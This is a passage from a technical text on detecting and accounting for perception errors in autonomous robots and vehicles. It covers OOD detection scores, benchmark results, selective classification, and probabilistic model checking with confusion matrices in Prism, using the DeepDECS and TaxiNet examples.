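After an alarm, an engineer can sometimes correct the scores without new labels, but only by assuming what kind of change has occurred. For covariate shift, the usual method is to reweight the old calibration images. If 20% of them show the warehouse at night and the vehicle now works at night 80% of the time, each night image counts four times as much and each daytime image a quarter as much. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states two conditions for this method. A given image must be as likely to show an obstacle as it was before, and the old images must cover every condition that the vehicle now meets. If none of the old images show dust, for example, reweighting cannot correct the scores for dusty conditions.

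Under label shift, the engineer can calculate the new frequency of obstacles from the belief rate. If the engine still asserts `obstacle` for 88% of obstacles and 2% of clear scenes, a rate of 10.6% implies that obstacles appear in (0.106 − 0.02)/(0.88 − 0.02) = 10% of images. The engineer would then lower the obstacle scores to match that frequency. If dust caused the low rate instead, half of the images still show an obstacle, and this correction makes the engine miss even more of them.

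Labelled images from the new conditions avoid that mistake. Han and colleagues calculate how many an engineer needs to set a separate conformal cut-off for each class. With $K$ classes, a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$ within each class and a chance $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, the minimum per class is

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(\delta/2K)}{\ln(1-\alpha)} \right\rceil$$

With two classes and $\delta = 0.05$, setting the cut-off takes at least 42 labelled images per class for a miss rate of 10%, 437 for 1% and 4,380 for 0.1%. An engine that denies an obstacle only when "obstacle" is outside the set would then falsely deny at most that share of obstacles. With fewer labels, the only safe cut-off is one that never rules an obstacle out. Halving the error in the cut-off's position takes about four times as many labels.

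As with the earlier error bounds, rare obstacles require labelling far more images than this, and the guarantee lasts only until conditions change again. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, which sets an acceptance threshold for each class in street scenes, recommends monitoring every class separately and recalibrating periodically. The engineer should choose the images to label at random from everything the camera recorded, including images for which the engine asserted nothing. A sample taken only from asserted beliefs would contain none of the obstacles that the engine had stopped reporting.

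## Can a separate check for unfamiliar inputs keep false beliefs out?

A monitor that tracks belief rates over many images can reveal dust on a lens, but it cannot stop a false belief about one unfamiliar object. That requires an out-of-distribution (OOD) check, which compares each image with the training data separately from the class prediction. These checks block some false beliefs, but they miss many unfamiliar objects that resemble a known class and flag many images that the network classifies correctly.

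### Why a confidence threshold is not enough

Softmax divides a total of one among the known classes, whatever the image shows. If the vehicle's camera views the floor through a sheet of glass, the scores for "obstacle", "clear floor" and "shadow" must still add up to one, and "clear floor" may well get 0.99.

The scores depend only on the differences between the logits. Logits of 8, 3 and 2 give a confidence of 0.99, and so do logits of 2, −3 and −4. High confidence therefore means one class fits much better than the others, which can be true even if none fits well.

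Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence can approach 1 on inputs that look nothing like the training data. Their theorem covers ReLU networks, which combine linear layers with a function that replaces negative numbers by zero. Such a network splits the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions. Within region $l$, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

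$$f(x) = V^l x + a^l$$

The matrix $V^l$ has one row per class. Suppose that no region's matrix has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ such that

$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the confidence tends to 1. Once an input is scaled up far enough, it stays in one region, where each logit changes at a constant rate. The rates differ between classes because the rows differ, so the gap between the logits keeps growing. For example, if two logits are $0.5\alpha + 1$ and $0.2\alpha + 3$, the gap is $0.3\alpha - 2$, and the confidence is 0.73 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.999 at $\alpha = 30$. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, but the gap still grows without limit, so neither temperature scaling nor a confidence threshold solves the problem.

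The condition on the rows is mild, and Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network is very unlikely to violate it. The requirement that inputs be unbounded is more restrictive. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and the theorem does not directly apply to images. The evidence about camera images comes from experiments, such as one by Ovadia and colleagues in which digit classifiers confidently classified letters as digits.

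Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training points, give every class nearly the same score far from the data. For ordinary networks, they added noise images during training and penalised confident predictions on them. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, while the error rate on the original task stayed similar.

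### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

The oldest score is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_c p_c$, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016. The engine already compares this confidence with its threshold, so using it for the OOD check only adds a second threshold on the same number.

The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as their differences:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

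Inputs with low energy count as familiar. The two images above get the same softmax probabilities, but their energies are about −8.0 and −2.0, so a check with a threshold of −5 would flag only the one with the small logits.

Distance scores use the network's features, the list of numbers $\phi(x)$ that it computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these features lie from the nearest class average $\mu_c$:

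$$u(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features of training images vary around their class averages. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the training images vary little. A related score uses the average distance to the $k$ nearest stored images instead.

An ensemble of $M$ networks offers its disagreement as a score. With $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$ for the entropy of one network's scores and $\bar p$ for the average of all their scores, it is

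$$D(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)})$$

If one network gives "obstacle" 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, the disagreement is 0.64. If both give it 0.5, as they might for an ambiguous image, the disagreement is zero. The entropy of the average, which DEGRE's gate uses, is 0.69 in both cases.

*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) compares the drawbacks of different scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Scores based on logits need no extra computation, but they often indicate more certainty as inputs move away from the training data, as one would expect from Hein and colleagues' theorem. Distance scores avoid this problem but need more computation or a store of images. The usual threshold for any of these scores is the value that 95% of familiar held-out images stay within. Setting it requires no unfamiliar images, but the check then flags 5%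 of familiar ones.

### Near and far

How well a check works depends on how unfamiliar the input is. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes far inputs, which lie far from the training set and are easy to detect, from near inputs, which lie close to its boundary. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a photograph of a house would be a far input, and a breed missing from the training photographs would be a near one.

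Benchmarks make this distinction less clearly. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the standard groups for ImageNet reflect how hard the images are to detect more than how similar their content is to ImageNet's, so checks can be expected to do worse on the near group.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026, *Fi-ImageNet-1k*) ran 21 checks on networks trained to recognise ImageNet's thousand classes. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar when each threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. The results are for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers they trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet.

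| Unfamiliar images | Usual group | Missed by the best check |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 5.8% |
| Textures | Far | 21.2% |
| NINCO | Near | 16.9% |
| SSB-Hard | Near | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | New in 2026 | 65.0% |

These figures overstate how well the checks would work in practice, because the best check differs from row to row and an engineer cannot know in advance which kind of unfamiliar input the vehicle will meet. But some of the older collections contain a few images of known classes, and the table counts it as a miss when a check correctly accepts one.

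The last row uses 655 photographs from ImageNet itself that are labelled as a known class but show something else, such as a Denison barb (a fish) labelled as an electric ray. They are an unusually hard test because people had already mistaken them for known classes. A warehouse robot could still meet objects like this, such as a new model of pallet truck that looks much like something it may safely ignore.

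Better networks helped only a little. Across all eight classifiers, the best check missed between 64% and 80% of these images. Rozumnyi and colleagues had more success with vision-language models, which can compare an image with the names of things outside the known classes. When they used a language model to list 20 close relatives of each class, the best model missed 51%. When they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects instead, it missed only 6%.

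No single check is a safe choice for every classifier. In 2022, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* reported that none of the prevalent methods beat the softmax baseline across a range of realistic failures. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 checks on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training, and found that the best check depended on the training. On average, detection improved with accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and then declined slightly. Some training methods that raise accuracy, including mixup, bring the features closer together, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. An engineer who retrains the classifier therefore has to test the check again, even if accuracy has gone up.

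### What the agent receives

Suppose the engine has thresholds of 0.9 for `obstacle` and 0.1 for `no_obstacle`, plus a threshold on unfamiliarity. There are four cases, and two ways of handling an unfamiliar image:

| Familiar? | Confident? | Example, with its obstacle score | Engine that returns "unknown" | Engine with a separate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Clear floor, 0.02 | `no_obstacle` | `no_obstacle` |
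| Yes | No | Box in deep shade, 0.60 | Nothing | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Sheet of glass, 0.02 | Nothing | `perception_unreliable` |
| No | No | Torn plastic sheeting, 0.50 | Nothing | `perception_unreliable` |

Without the OOD check, the engine would report the sheet of glass as `no_obstacle`. In the other three rows, the confidence thresholds alone prevent a false belief.

If the engine just returns "unknown", the agent cannot distinguish the shaded box from the glass, although they call for different responses. A second look from closer up may settle what the box is. It won't help with the glass, which will be just as unfamiliar in the next image. With a separate belief, the programmer can write a plan for this case and put it ahead of the others:

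```
+!cross [perform] : {B perception_unreliable} <- stop, call_operator;
```

This plan comes first, so it also protects a vehicle whose later plan has the guard `~B obstacle`. If the engine only returned "unknown", that vehicle would drive into the glass.

The belief's name implies more than the check can establish, because the camera may be working perfectly and showing something new. The agent could check by turning to look elsewhere, since a camera fault would probably make that view unfamiliar too.

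A check can also make the vehicle less safe. If an unfamiliar object scores 0.95 for "obstacle", an engine that returns "unknown" withholds the belief that would have stopped the vehicle. An engineer can avoid this by letting the check block only `no_obstacle`. This lets some false alarms through, but they do far less harm than a collision.

The new belief adds little verification work if the engine uses it to replace everything the camera reports. Four facts that can each be asserted, denied or unknown have 81 combinations, and the flag then adds one more, for 82. This requires the engine to delete its earlier beliefs when it raises the flag. If the flag can occur alongside any of the 81 combinations, there are 162.

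*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) defines such a flag more precisely, though for a robot controller rather than a BDI agent. The paper sets a limit on perception error and designs the controller to tolerate errors up to that limit. An OOD detector then predicts when the error exceeds it. For an agent, the equivalent would be to state in the proof which perception errors the ordinary plans can tolerate, and to raise `perception_unreliable` when the check predicts worse ones.

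### Combining the two scores

The gate treats an image just past the unfamiliarity threshold like one far beyond it, and ignores how strongly the network favours its answer. Unified uncertainty calibration (U2C), the method that Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz propose, puts both kinds of doubt into one softmax:

$$s(x) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{z_1}{T}, \dots, \frac{z_K}{T},\ \tau(u(x))\right)$$

Here $u(x)$ is any unfamiliarity score and $\tau$ is a fitted function that turns it into an extra logit. An engineer obtains $\tau$ as follows:

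1. Collect labelled familiar images that played no part in training, and fit the temperature $T$.
2. Find the 5% with the highest unfamiliarity scores and change their label to "none of these".
3. Fit $\tau$ by minimising the cross-entropy over all the classes, including the new one.

The engine then works like the earlier rule with a "none of these" class, except that the extra logit comes from the unfamiliarity score, so nobody has to collect images of other things. As before, an extra logit of 4.0 exceeds a logit of 3.4 for "obstacle". With the same unfamiliarity score but a scaled logit of 9 for "obstacle", "obstacle" gets a probability above 0.99 and the engine asserts it.

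This flexibility lets the agent keep a belief about a familiar but slightly unusual box that a fixed gate might have rejected. But the agent will also accept "clear floor" when a sheet of glass produces a large logit for it. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz call the cases with high unfamiliarity and even higher logits the "Dunning-Kruger" region, after the tendency of people with little knowledge to overestimate what they know. To keep this region small, they suggest choosing an unfamiliarity score that grows faster than the logits.

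They compared U2C with a rule that rejects an image if its unfamiliarity is above the threshold and otherwise asserts the top class. The table gives error rates in percent, with the simple rule first and U2C second. Misclassifying or rejecting a familiar image counts as an error, as does accepting an unfamiliar one.

| Images | Largest logit | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (ImageNet) | 25.2 → 25.4 | 34.1 → 33.6 | 27.4 → 27.1 |
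| Near (NINCO) | 77.2 → 75.0 | 30.8 → 30.4 | 73.3 → 68.2 |
| Near (SSB-Hard) | 84.8 → 83.1 | 47.2 → 47.2 | 87.1 → 85.1 |
| Far (iNaturalist) | 51.8 → 48.3 | 16.5 → 14.3 | 58.5 → 51.1 |
| Far (Textures) | 52.9 → 50.0 | 28.0 → 24.9 | 10.5 → 9.3 |

U2C helped in most cases, but the choice of score mattered far more. On NINCO, replacing the largest logit with the Mahalanobis distance cut the error by 46 points, while U2C never cut it by more than about 5. But the Mahalanobis distance's error on familiar images was 24.9% on the half used to set the threshold and 34.1% on the other half, which suggests that the threshold did not generalize to new images.

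The comparison also leaves out the confidence threshold. An engine with the four-way table above would reject some of these unfamiliar images for low confidence, so U2C's advantage over it could be smaller.

The new class's score is also not a reliable estimate of the probability that an image is unfamiliar, because the fit uses no unfamiliar images and the 5% is arbitrary. On NINCO, U2C reduced the expected calibration error for the largest-logit score from 40.3% to 37.0%, which is still too high for setting cut-offs based on how harmful each kind of error would be.

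### Most flags are false alarms

Unfamiliar images are usually rare, which limits how much the agent can learn from a flag. Suppose the vehicle records 10,000 frames, 1% of them unfamiliar, and the check flags 5% of familiar frames and 60% of unfamiliar ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Unfamiliar | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |

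Only 60 of the 555 flagged frames (11%) are unfamiliar, and the check misses another 40 unfamiliar frames. How many of those 40 become false beliefs depends on the classifier's confidence in its labels for them.

Catching more unfamiliar frames hardly changes the share of flags that are right, because the 495 false alarms outnumber the correct flags in every case. The share would be 17% with the 98.8% detection rate for iNaturalist plants and 7% with the 35% rate for Fi-ImageNet-1k. For half of the flags to be right while the check still catches 60 unfamiliar frames, it could flag at most 0.6% of familiar ones. A threshold that strict would normally catch fewer than 60 unfamiliar frames.

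At ten frames a second, 10,000 frames take about 17 minutes, so a vehicle that called an operator for every false alarm would make about 30 calls a minute. Errors in different frames are rarely independent, but if they were, requiring flags in three of the last five frames would cut the false alarms from 495 to about 11 and raise the detection rate from 60% to 68%.

The agent therefore needs a response that it can carry out often without much disruption. Slowing down for a flagged frame may be acceptable when stopping is not. The engineer could also reserve `perception_unreliable` for flags that persist and return "unknown" for isolated ones.

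### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Some researchers object that these checks detect unfamiliar inputs when they should detect the network's errors, which are what mislead an agent. A network can classify unfamiliar images correctly and familiar ones wrongly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how much safety a perfect OOD check would provide. They could simulate one because they knew the source of each test image. They ran the test with two networks and 27 collections of unfamiliar images, which included images of new classes, altered images and images designed to fool the network.

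With new classes, the perfect check missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because these were errors on familiar images. It missed more with altered images and attacks. It also rejected correct answers. For example, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80% on photographs brightened by a factor of two, so rejecting them all would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

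The 7% depends on the share of unfamiliar images in the test, which is far higher than a vehicle would meet. In the earlier example of 10,000 frames, 100 are unfamiliar. If the network misclassifies all of those and 2% of the 9,900 familiar frames, it makes 298 errors. A perfect OOD check would miss the 198 errors on familiar frames, about two thirds of the total.

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that the usual scores don't measure unfamiliarity either, because a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, where guessing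 gives 0.5.

Scores based on logits have a different weakness, because they measure uncertainty about which known class is right. A check that uses them can reject a familiar photograph because it shows two known objects, and accept an unfamiliar one that the network classifies confidently. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, these scores missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

Li and colleagues also examine the common remedies:

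- Ensemble disagreement shrinks as the networks see more familiar data, although strange objects remain just as strange.
- Larger networks separate the features better, but slowly. Even one pretrained on internet-scale data left over 5% of error that no distance score could remove on a hard collection.
- An extra class works only for objects like those in its training images. A network that learned "other" from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which looked more like its known class of porcupines.

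These results rule out building a general detector of unfamiliar inputs from a classifier, but a check can still be useful against particular kinds, as the low miss rates on far images show. If engineers know what is likely to appear in the warehouse, they can test for it.

### Checking for errors directly

Guérin and colleagues propose judging a check by the network errors it catches. This changes the test but leaves most existing scores as they are. They also found that one check caught slightly more errors, 77% instead of 75%, when the images used to define "familiar" left out those the network had misclassified.

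Several of the same researchers later tried this on an aircraft landing system. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared three monitors for a network that finds the runway in camera images. The first tests whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the intended operating conditions. The second tests the image for unusual brightness, saturation, detail or number of edges. The third tests whether the network's internal values resemble those from its correct detections. The table gives percentages of all 2,212 test images, except in the last column, which is calculated from the others.

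| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Of the monitors Dario and colleagues tested, only the one that checks the network's internal values clearly picked out errors. The network was wrong on 20% of the images, so 20% of the images rejected by a random monitor would be errors. The operating-condition and image-statistics monitors barely beat that. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other because their gains nearly add up, but the gains from random rejections would nearly add up as well.

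The result was different when Dario and colleagues damaged the images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of them. The monitor of internal values caught errors on only 5%, while the monitor of image statistics caught every error by rejecting every image. Under moderate blur, it again rejected every image, including the 58% on which the network was right. A vehicle with this monitor would be safe in the blur but unable to move. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical systems.

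The two kinds of check therefore fail in different conditions. A monitor that learned from the network's correct detections on clean images can become less accurate when the images degrade, which is when a simple test of brightness or sharpness works best. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which the image looks valid and the output is confident, but the internal features the network relies on are absent. It proposes discarding such predictions. The guard for TaxiNet likewise checks whether the values of the network's neurons satisfy certain rules.

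### One rule for errors and unfamiliar inputs

An engine needs to reject both unfamiliar (out-of-distribution, or OOD) images and familiar ones that the network probably misclassifies. Researchers have studied this joint problem since about 2022, although *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that most evaluations still measure the two separately. Separate measurements can overstate or understate how much an OOD check helps the engine. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) found that better OOD detection often makes the joint result worse. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) points out that OOD checks tend to reject misclassified familiar images, and that an ordinary OOD test counts these rejections as errors even though they help the engine.

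Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derived the best possible rule. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the network's answer is wrong if the image is familiar. Let $g(x)$ be the likelihood of the image among unfamiliar inputs divided by its likelihood among familiar ones. The engineer sets the smallest share $t$ of familiar images that the engine must accept, and a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for the harm of accepting unfamiliar ones. The engine should accept an image if

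$$r(x) + \frac{\alpha\, t}{1 - \alpha}\, g(x) \le \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold that meets the target $t$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $t = 0.9$, the weight on $g$ is 0.9. Take three images and an illustrative threshold of 0.5:

| Image | $r$ | $g$ | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear floor | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.14 | Accept |
| Box in deep shade | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.54 | Reject |
| Sheet of glass | 0.02 | 3 | 2.72 | Reject |

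Because the rule adds the two terms, high confidence cannot cancel strong evidence of unfamiliarity. An earlier method, SIRC, multiplies them instead. With softmax confidence as its main score, it rejects images for which

$$(1 - p_{(1)})\left(1 + e^{-b(s_2(x) - a)}\right)$$

is too large, where $s_2$ measures familiarity and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted on familiar images. If the glass has a confidence of 0.999 and a second factor of 50, its total is 0.05. A familiar box with a confidence of 0.9 and a factor of 1.1 has a total of 0.11, so SIRC would reject the box before the glass. Franc and colleagues found that SIRC performs well in practice, but that the sum does better when good estimates of $r$ and $g$ are available.

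Estimating $g$ is the hard part. Franc and colleagues proved that no method can learn a near-optimal rule from familiar data alone if it has to work for every possible kind of unfamiliar input, because familiar images don't show where the unfamiliar ones will lie. Their method also uses unlabelled inputs recorded while the system is running, which include both kinds. It trains a second network to distinguish these recordings from the original data and calculates $g$ from that network's output. In their experiments, this method beat SIRC and the OOD checks they compared it with.

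A vehicle can collect such recordings without anyone labelling them, but they help only with the kinds of unfamiliar object they contain. If nobody left glass in an aisle during the recording, the estimate of $g$ for glass is again a guess from other images, and the engine may still report that the floor is clear.

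## How can errors in the beliefs be included in the formal proof?

An engineer must assume that the agent always notices obstacles to conclude from the agent's proof that the vehicle stops for them. No real network detects every obstacle. Measured error rates can replace the assumption of perfect detection, and the conclusion is then a probability, such as a 2% chance of hitting a given obstacle.

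### A confusion matrix inside a Markov chain

A confusion matrix is a table of how often each true class leads to each report. The earlier illustrative test gave the row for when there is an obstacle, with probabilities of 0.88 for `obstacle`, 0.10 for neither belief and 0.02 for `no_obstacle`. An engineer can use these three numbers in the proof in place of separate models of the camera, the network and the abstraction engine.

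Together with the agent's plans, they form a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), a model of a system that moves between finitely many states with fixed probabilities. In the language of Prism, a model checker for such chains, the row becomes one line:

```
[] look & obstacle -> 0.88:(belief'=1) + 0.10:(belief'=0) + 0.02:(belief'=2);
```

Here 0 stands for neither belief, 1 for `obstacle` and 2 for `no_obstacle`. The engineer then asks for `P=? [F collision]`, the probability that the system eventually (`F`) reaches a collision.

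Consider a vehicle that faces one obstacle, and that slows down and looks again when it holds neither belief. Let $x$ be the probability that it eventually drives at the obstacle. Each time it looks, it drives at the obstacle immediately with probability 0.02 and has to look again with probability 0.10. So $x = 0.02 + 0.10x$, which gives $x \approx 0.022$. Prism solves systems of many such equations. The table shows the results of this method for both of the earlier programs, before and after recalibration at a temperature of 2.

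| The vehicle drives on | Scores | Hits a given obstacle | Hits at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if it believes the floor is clear | Raw | 2.2% | 20% |
| Only if it believes the floor is clear | Recalibrated | 0.6% | 6% |
| Unless it believes there is an obstacle | Raw | 12% | 72% |
| Unless it believes there is an obstacle | Recalibrated | 21% | 91% |

All four versions have the verified property that the agent tries to stop if it believes there is an obstacle.

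### From AJPF to Prism

An engineer could write the agent's plans into the chain by hand, but the result would then describe the handwritten copy, which might differ from the program. Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, avoid this by having AJPF export its own model of the program. The export has three steps:

1. Java PathFinder, the Java model checker underneath AJPF, runs the program through all its branches and numbers each state it reaches.
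2. AJPF records the transitions between these states. For each state, it also records whether certain propositions hold, for example whether the agent believes there is an obstacle. It skips its own test of the property.
3. AJPF writes the resulting graph in the input language of another model checker, such as Prism.

The graph leaves out everything else in the agent's memory, so the engineer has to choose the propositions beforehand.

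For the vehicle, the engineer must also change the environment. The random environment in the original proof generates only beliefs, but a collision depends on whether there is really an obstacle. The new environment therefore first determines whether there is an obstacle, then generates a belief using the probabilities in the matrix row for that case.

The paper's motivating example is a robot that hands a table leg to a person. It should let go only when the person is ready, which it judges from their gaze and hand position. Given figures for how reliable the sensors are and how people behave, Prism could calculate the probability that the robot eventually drops the leg. AJPF's own property language cannot express queries about probability.

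Dennis and colleagues point out that running the Java program is the slow part, so it saves time to run it once and then check many properties on the exported graph. Recalibrating the network changes the error rates, and so the probabilities on the transitions, but it leaves the graph's structure unchanged provided that no probability becomes zero or stops being zero. An engineer could then enter the new probabilities without running AJPF again.

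One objection is that exporting to another tool breaks the direct link between the program and the proof. Dennis and colleagues reply that AJPF was already testing properties on an automatically generated abstraction, so passing that abstraction to another tool changes little. An engineer can also still run the original AJPF check for a property that must hold whatever the network does.

The exported agent still works with plain facts. If each belief came with its confidence in hundredths, the checker would have to consider 101 values for every fact. Adding one more fact, which records whether the prediction passed a reliability test, would give the agent uncertain beliefs with fewer cases to check.

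### DeepDECS

Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, built their DeepDECS method around such a flag. Their main example is a mobile robot that travels between waypoints and may meet another moving robot. A network uses the other robot's relative position, speed, angle and rate of turn to predict whether the two are on a collision course. The controller, the program that makes the decision, then sends the robot on or has it wait and look again. The probability that the robot completes the journey without a collision must be at least 0.9.

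The method has four steps:

1. Recalibrate the network by temperature scaling, and flag a prediction as checked if its confidence is at least 0.8.
2. Split the labelled test inputs by flag, and make a separate confusion matrix for each group.
3. Write a DTMC of the system as if perception were perfect. A software tool then adds the errors from the matrices.
4. Search for controller settings that meet the requirements.

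While the robot is running, the controller receives the predicted class and the flag. It never sees the true class or the confidence.

These are the counts for the 49,000 test inputs:

| True situation | Prediction | Checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| On collision course | On course | 2,302 | 2,786 |
| On collision course | Not on course | 180 | 353 |
| Not on collision course | Not on course | 25,095 | 8,571 |
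| Not on collision course | On course | 1,266 | 8,447 |

Checked predictions are right 95% of the time and unchecked ones 56% of the time, so the flag looks like a good guide to reliability. But the 95% comes mostly from one class. A checked "on course" is right only 64.5% of the time, because just 11.5% of the test inputs are on a collision course and even a small error rate on the rest produces many false alarms. The DTMC assumes that 25% are on course, which changes these figures considerably:

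| Prediction | Checked | Right in the test set | Right if 25% are on course |
|---|---|---|---|
| On course | Yes | 64.5% | 82.4% |
| On course | No | 24.8% | 45.9% |
| Not on course | Yes | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Not on course | No | 96.0% | 90.4% |

The flag is most useful for "not on course" predictions, because a false one can cause a collision, whereas a false "on course" makes the robot wait. At 25%, the flag separates "not on course" predictions with an error rate of 1.8% from those with an error rate of 9.6%.

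The DTMC requires the probability of each combination of prediction and flag, given the true class. Equation (11) in the paper divides each count by all test inputs of that class. For the 5,621 inputs on a collision course, the probability of a correct prediction that passes the check is therefore 2,302/5,621, or 0.41. The printed example instead divides by the 2,482 inputs that passed the check and gets 0.93, which is the accuracy among those inputs. The four probabilities for one true class should sum to one, but the printed ones sum to two. (The example also has 242 where the matrix has 180.) The software tool takes the raw counts as input, so the error probably affects only the example.

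### What the flag is worth

The controller has four settings, one for the probability of waiting after each pair of prediction and flag. Calinescu and colleagues tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which makes 14,641 combinations. For each combination, Prism calculated the probability of a collision-free journey and the expected travel time. They discarded the combinations where that probability was below 0.9 and kept those that no other combination beat on both measures. This took less than an hour on a laptop.

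A hand calculation from their counts shows how the flag helps. It uses their assumptions that another robot is nearby 80% of the time, that a nearby robot is on a collision course 25% of the time, and that both are redrawn after every wait. It counts a collision only if the robot sets off while the other one is on course to hit it.

| The robot waits after | Journeys to the next waypoint without a collision | Average number of waits |
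|---|---|---|
| Every "on course" | 97.2% | 0.46 |
| Every "on course" and every unchecked "not on course" | 98.8% | 0.81 |
| Every "on course" and a random 83% of "not on course" | 98.8% | 2.52 |

The last row shows a controller without the flag. It can be as safe as the controller in the second row only by waiting about three times as often, because it cannot distinguish doubtful "not on course" predictions from the rest.

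A BDI agent could use the second rule directly. The engine would assert `checked` along with the prediction, and the plan for driving on would have the guard `{B not_on_course, B checked}`. If each setting is "wait" or "go", there are only sixteen possible controllers, so an engineer could export and compare them all.

Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding another check never makes the best available controller worse. A controller can ignore the new flag by using the same setting whether the flag is true or false, and its results then stay the same. Even a check that is consistently wrong helps, since the matrices show that the controller should trust the predictions that fail it. Calinescu and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast that always predicts sun on rainy days, whose regular users learn to take an umbrella when it predicts sun.

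The proof treats the probabilities in the matrices as exact. But each extra check doubles the number of matrices estimated from the same test data, so some cells may hold only a few errors. A search over controllers could then favour a controller that benefits from chance fluctuations in these counts. Extra checks also take time. The confidence check took 0.2 milliseconds, but adding a test of whether a small change to the input could alter the prediction raised the total to as much as 110 milliseconds.

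In the experiments, the second check helped, but much less than the first. The best controllers for the robot used both. The other application was a system that alerts inattentive drivers of partly automated cars, using a network that sorts drivers into three levels of attention. There, the second check made almost no difference once the controller had the confidence flag.

Ignoring perception errors altogether was much worse. When Calinescu and colleagues chose controllers as if the network were always right, the calculated results differed from what the controllers achieved once errors were included. None of the calculated results for the driver-alert system met its risk and nuisance requirements.

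### TaxiNet and its guard

Several of the same researchers applied the method to camera images in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023). They studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The researchers divided the distances into five classes and the headings into three, and made a confusion matrix for each from 11,108 images. Prism then calculated the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns by more than 35 degrees. The size of the chain does not depend on the size of the network, and Prism analysed a run of 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

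They also added a guard that uses rules they had extracted from TaxiNet. These rules link certain patterns of neuron values to errors of more than one metre or five degrees. If an image matches such a pattern, it fails the guard and the system takes another. After a set number of failures in a row (ten in the published code), the system aborts.

| True heading | Images | Passed the guard | Right, all images | Right, images that passed |
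|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 78.7% | 67.5% | 72.7% |
| Left | 2,101 | 94.8% | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| Right | 1,972 | 80.9% | 51.6% | 63.2% |
| All | 11,108 | 82.1% | 70.0% | 76.0% |

The guard rejected 1,983 images. TaxiNet had the heading wrong on 1,143 of these and right on 840. Another 2,190 images with wrong headings passed, so the guard caught about a third of the heading errors. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, this was enough to lower the calculated probability of both kinds of accident, and the probability of aborting was very small.

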